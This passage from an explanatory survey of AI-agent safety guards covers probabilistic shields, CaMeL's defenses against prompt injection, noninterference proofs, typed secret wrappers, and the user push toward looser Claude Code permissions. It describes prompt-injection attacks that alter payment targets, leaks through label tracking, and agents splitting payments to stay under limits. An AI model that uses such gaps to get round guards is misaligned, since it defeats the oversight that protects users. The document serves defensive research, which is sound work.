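risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), over all possible next states s′

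where P is the probability of reaching s′ and V(s′) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy could achieve from there. If moves on the ice fail 10% of the time, V is 0.1 at B2, so stepping onto the ice has a risk of 10%. A shield with a limit of 15% allows it.

The same shield also allows the robot to step onto the ice repeatedly. After ten crossings, the probability that it has fallen into the pit is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that limits on single actions don't guarantee a limit on total risk.

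Heck and colleagues prove that any shield that always keeps the total risk within a limit will sometimes block a policy that would have stayed within it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a fatal button, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that presses the button only in the left room stays within the limit, but one that presses it in both rooms always fails. A shield that observes the robot in the left room can't tell which policy the robot is following. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that use the history of earlier choices. These are safe and block less than the alternatives, but they can need large records of past runs.

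Shielding has had few applications in reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the effort of modeling the environment. Their library solves much of the software problem and automatically builds models for some small grid worlds, including some with slippery floors or hostile agents. For other environments, engineers still have to write the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the environment's probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

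Poor perception is harder to fix. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tested shields that receive only a learned model's estimate of the state. On a simulated aircraft-taxiing task, one existing shield failed in 9% of runs and left the aircraft stuck, with no allowed action, in the other 91%. In another comparison, the paper's own shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also reports that its shield made the agent safer but more likely to get stuck. By the data processing inequality, a shield can't recover information that the sensor didn't supply.

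### Tracking where data came from

An assistant that reads email and calls tools has too many possible states to fit in a small map, so CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, controls where the assistant's information may go. CaMeL consists of two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The privileged model reads the user's request, but not untrusted text, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can only return values, not call tools. The interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is code that allows or denies the call based on these labels.

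Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder.

| Step in the program | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Labels the email as untrusted |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | Labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email |
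| Send the reminder to that address | Sends it if the address is known and trusted, otherwise asks the user |

Text planted in the email can't add another step, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The text could still change the address, so CaMeL adds labels to an earlier design by Willison that had only the two models. Like the proposed planning stream, the privileged model can read instructions but not documents. Ordinary code between the two models enforces this separation, whereas the planning stream would rely on a mask inside a single model.

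### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that read untrusted data. They ran each task three times, with and without the policy checks. Both versions kept the two separate models, so neither was undefended.

| Model and version | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
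| GPT-5.2, no policy checks | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policy checks | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policy checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policy checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped the few attacks that the two-model split had let through. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test had only 16 different tasks, but it was similar for both models. The test probably understates the benefit of the checks. In about two-thirds of its task-attack pairings, the attack needs a tool that the agent's program would never call, so the split alone is usually enough.

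*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, but a small percentage of attacks against it succeeded.

Much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the rule rather than from CaMeL's code. For example, a rule that untrusted text may never determine who gets paid blocks some tasks in which the agent must read a bill from a file and pay it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied two data-tracking policies to the same kind of agent. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the stricter one.

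### What CaMeL leaves unproved

The strongest guarantee for systems of this kind is noninterference. It requires that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the results that should depend only on trusted inputs have the same probabilities in both. For secrets, it requires that changing only the secret does not change what outsiders observe.

CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its label tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an account holds more than €1,000. The interpreter marks the flag as secret only if it carries out the change. Otherwise the flag stays public, and anyone who reads it can infer that the account holds €1,000 or less. CaMeL also reruns a failed program from outside the interpreter, so an observer can learn a little more about a secret from whether each attempt passed the policy.

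*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and proves a weaker property, control-flow integrity, which means that execution keeps to the plan. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, the invoice's text determines whether the agent pays. In one banking task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Without policy checks, the file's contents could then trigger any of those branches.

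Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a language model writes while running. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The guarantee does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes.

Their own agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. The language lets a program endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it acceptable for a given purpose. Both successful attacks used an endorsement in a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file requested. Without endorsements, the agent would have resisted both attacks but couldn't have done the task. Information-flow rules can establish that a payment request came from a file, but not whether the request is genuine.

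### Checking a program before it runs

A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects operations that the language forbids. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to protect secrets. The agent writes its actions as Scala code, and secret data arrive inside a wrapper. The agent can run a calculation on the wrapped data only if the calculation can't also write a file, use the network or affect anything else outside itself. The result stays wrapped too. The design treats the agent's model as untrusted and allows for the possibility that it cooperates fully with an attacker.

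They tested two models in 131 trials each. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.6% | 100% |

The wrapper removed the difference between a model that usually refused to reveal secrets and one that often revealed them when asked directly. It also had little effect on task performance. On simulated customer service tasks, agents that wrote checked code did slightly better than agents with ordinary tools, and on software repairs one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These tasks rarely require an agent to send a secret somewhere forbidden, which probably explains why the wrapper reduced performance so much less than CaMeL's policies did.

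The guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers, information revealed through timing, or outside programs that the agent has permission to start.

### Rules that nobody can write exactly

Software can easily check a rule like "The tank must hold less than 100 liters", but not "Don't mislead the customer", because nobody can list the states in which a customer has been misled. A developer can train a classifier to recognize those states, but the limit is then subject to the classifier's mistakes. Even a rule about pedestrians depends on a learned symbol, which may not correspond to actual pedestrians.

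Exact rules also allow harmful combinations of permitted steps. An agent could split a payment to stay under a transfer limit, or leak a secret if it has separate permissions to read it and to send messages. A rule that covers the whole sequence can prevent this. A limit on the day's total stops the split payment because the checker keeps a running sum. Labels similarly carry information about an earlier step, such as reading the secret, forward to the step that sends the message.

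CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a program that checks the whole plan before it starts. It can require that a human approves before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, or that the agent eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. A checker that only blocks actions can't enforce the second rule, because there is no action to block when the agent leaves a ticket open. The program simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. The people who write the rules still have to anticipate which combinations of actions are dangerous.

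### Pressure to widen permissions

The people who run a system can loosen its limits even if training can't. The most cautious arrangement is a tool AI, which gives advice and leaves the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky defended this idea with the example of Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. Calculating the best action and carrying it out are separate steps, and programmers can leave out the second.

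Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement won't last, because people want results rather than advice and human checks limit overall speed more as AI gets faster. If the checks take half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this economic argument. Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and how much computation to spend. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes the agent has had enough training to know when acting is a mistake.

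Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows this pressure. It used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

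In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the approval requests, by default, with a learned classifier that blocks risky actions. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, they stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the company was defending its own decision, but the 97% approval rate also suggests that the requests provided little protection.

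The new mode is stricter in one respect, because it ignores the broadest of the users' permission rules, but it replaces a fixed rule to ask a person with a learned guard. A sandbox would keep the limit in ordinary code, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since engineers have to configure each new capability.

### Trusting as little as possible

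Engineers who build railway signals and flight controls have long worked with parts they can't fully trust. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply these engineers' methods to AI. They recommend relying as little as possible on the learned parts and putting the effort into small, conventional guards that people can fully understand.

Testing alone can't justify much trust in a learned component. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers would need about three million independent tests without a failure. For critical control systems, the target is often one failure in a billion. Engineers can establish such reliability only if they also understand how the component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks at present.

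A guard that misses one dangerous action in a million limits the damage even if the model proposes only dangerous actions, provided those actions resemble the ones the engineers analyzed. But a trained model may concentrate on the few actions that the guard misses, so a proof covering every input is more useful here than a low failure rate.

The part that needs such care can be fairly small. Odersky and colleagues' reusable library is about 1,000 lines long, but the guarantee also depends on the Scala compiler and the software that runs the code.

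Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this approach needs well-defined requirements. Where harm is hard to define, engineers can often limit the means of causing it. For example, no rule can ensure that a sales agent never misleads a customer, but ordinary code can cap what the agent may charge, which limits how much money some lies can cost the customer.

Guards are harder to build when they need learned perception, as in a self-driving car, where the guard also has to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different detectors and restricting each to narrow conditions in which engineers can test it thoroughly. This reduces the trust placed in any one network but doesn't remove it.

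They also warn that many failures happen because engineers define the system too narrowly, leaving out the people and organizations around it. By that reasoning, a coding agent's system includes the user who approves 97% of its requests and anyone who can switch off the checks.
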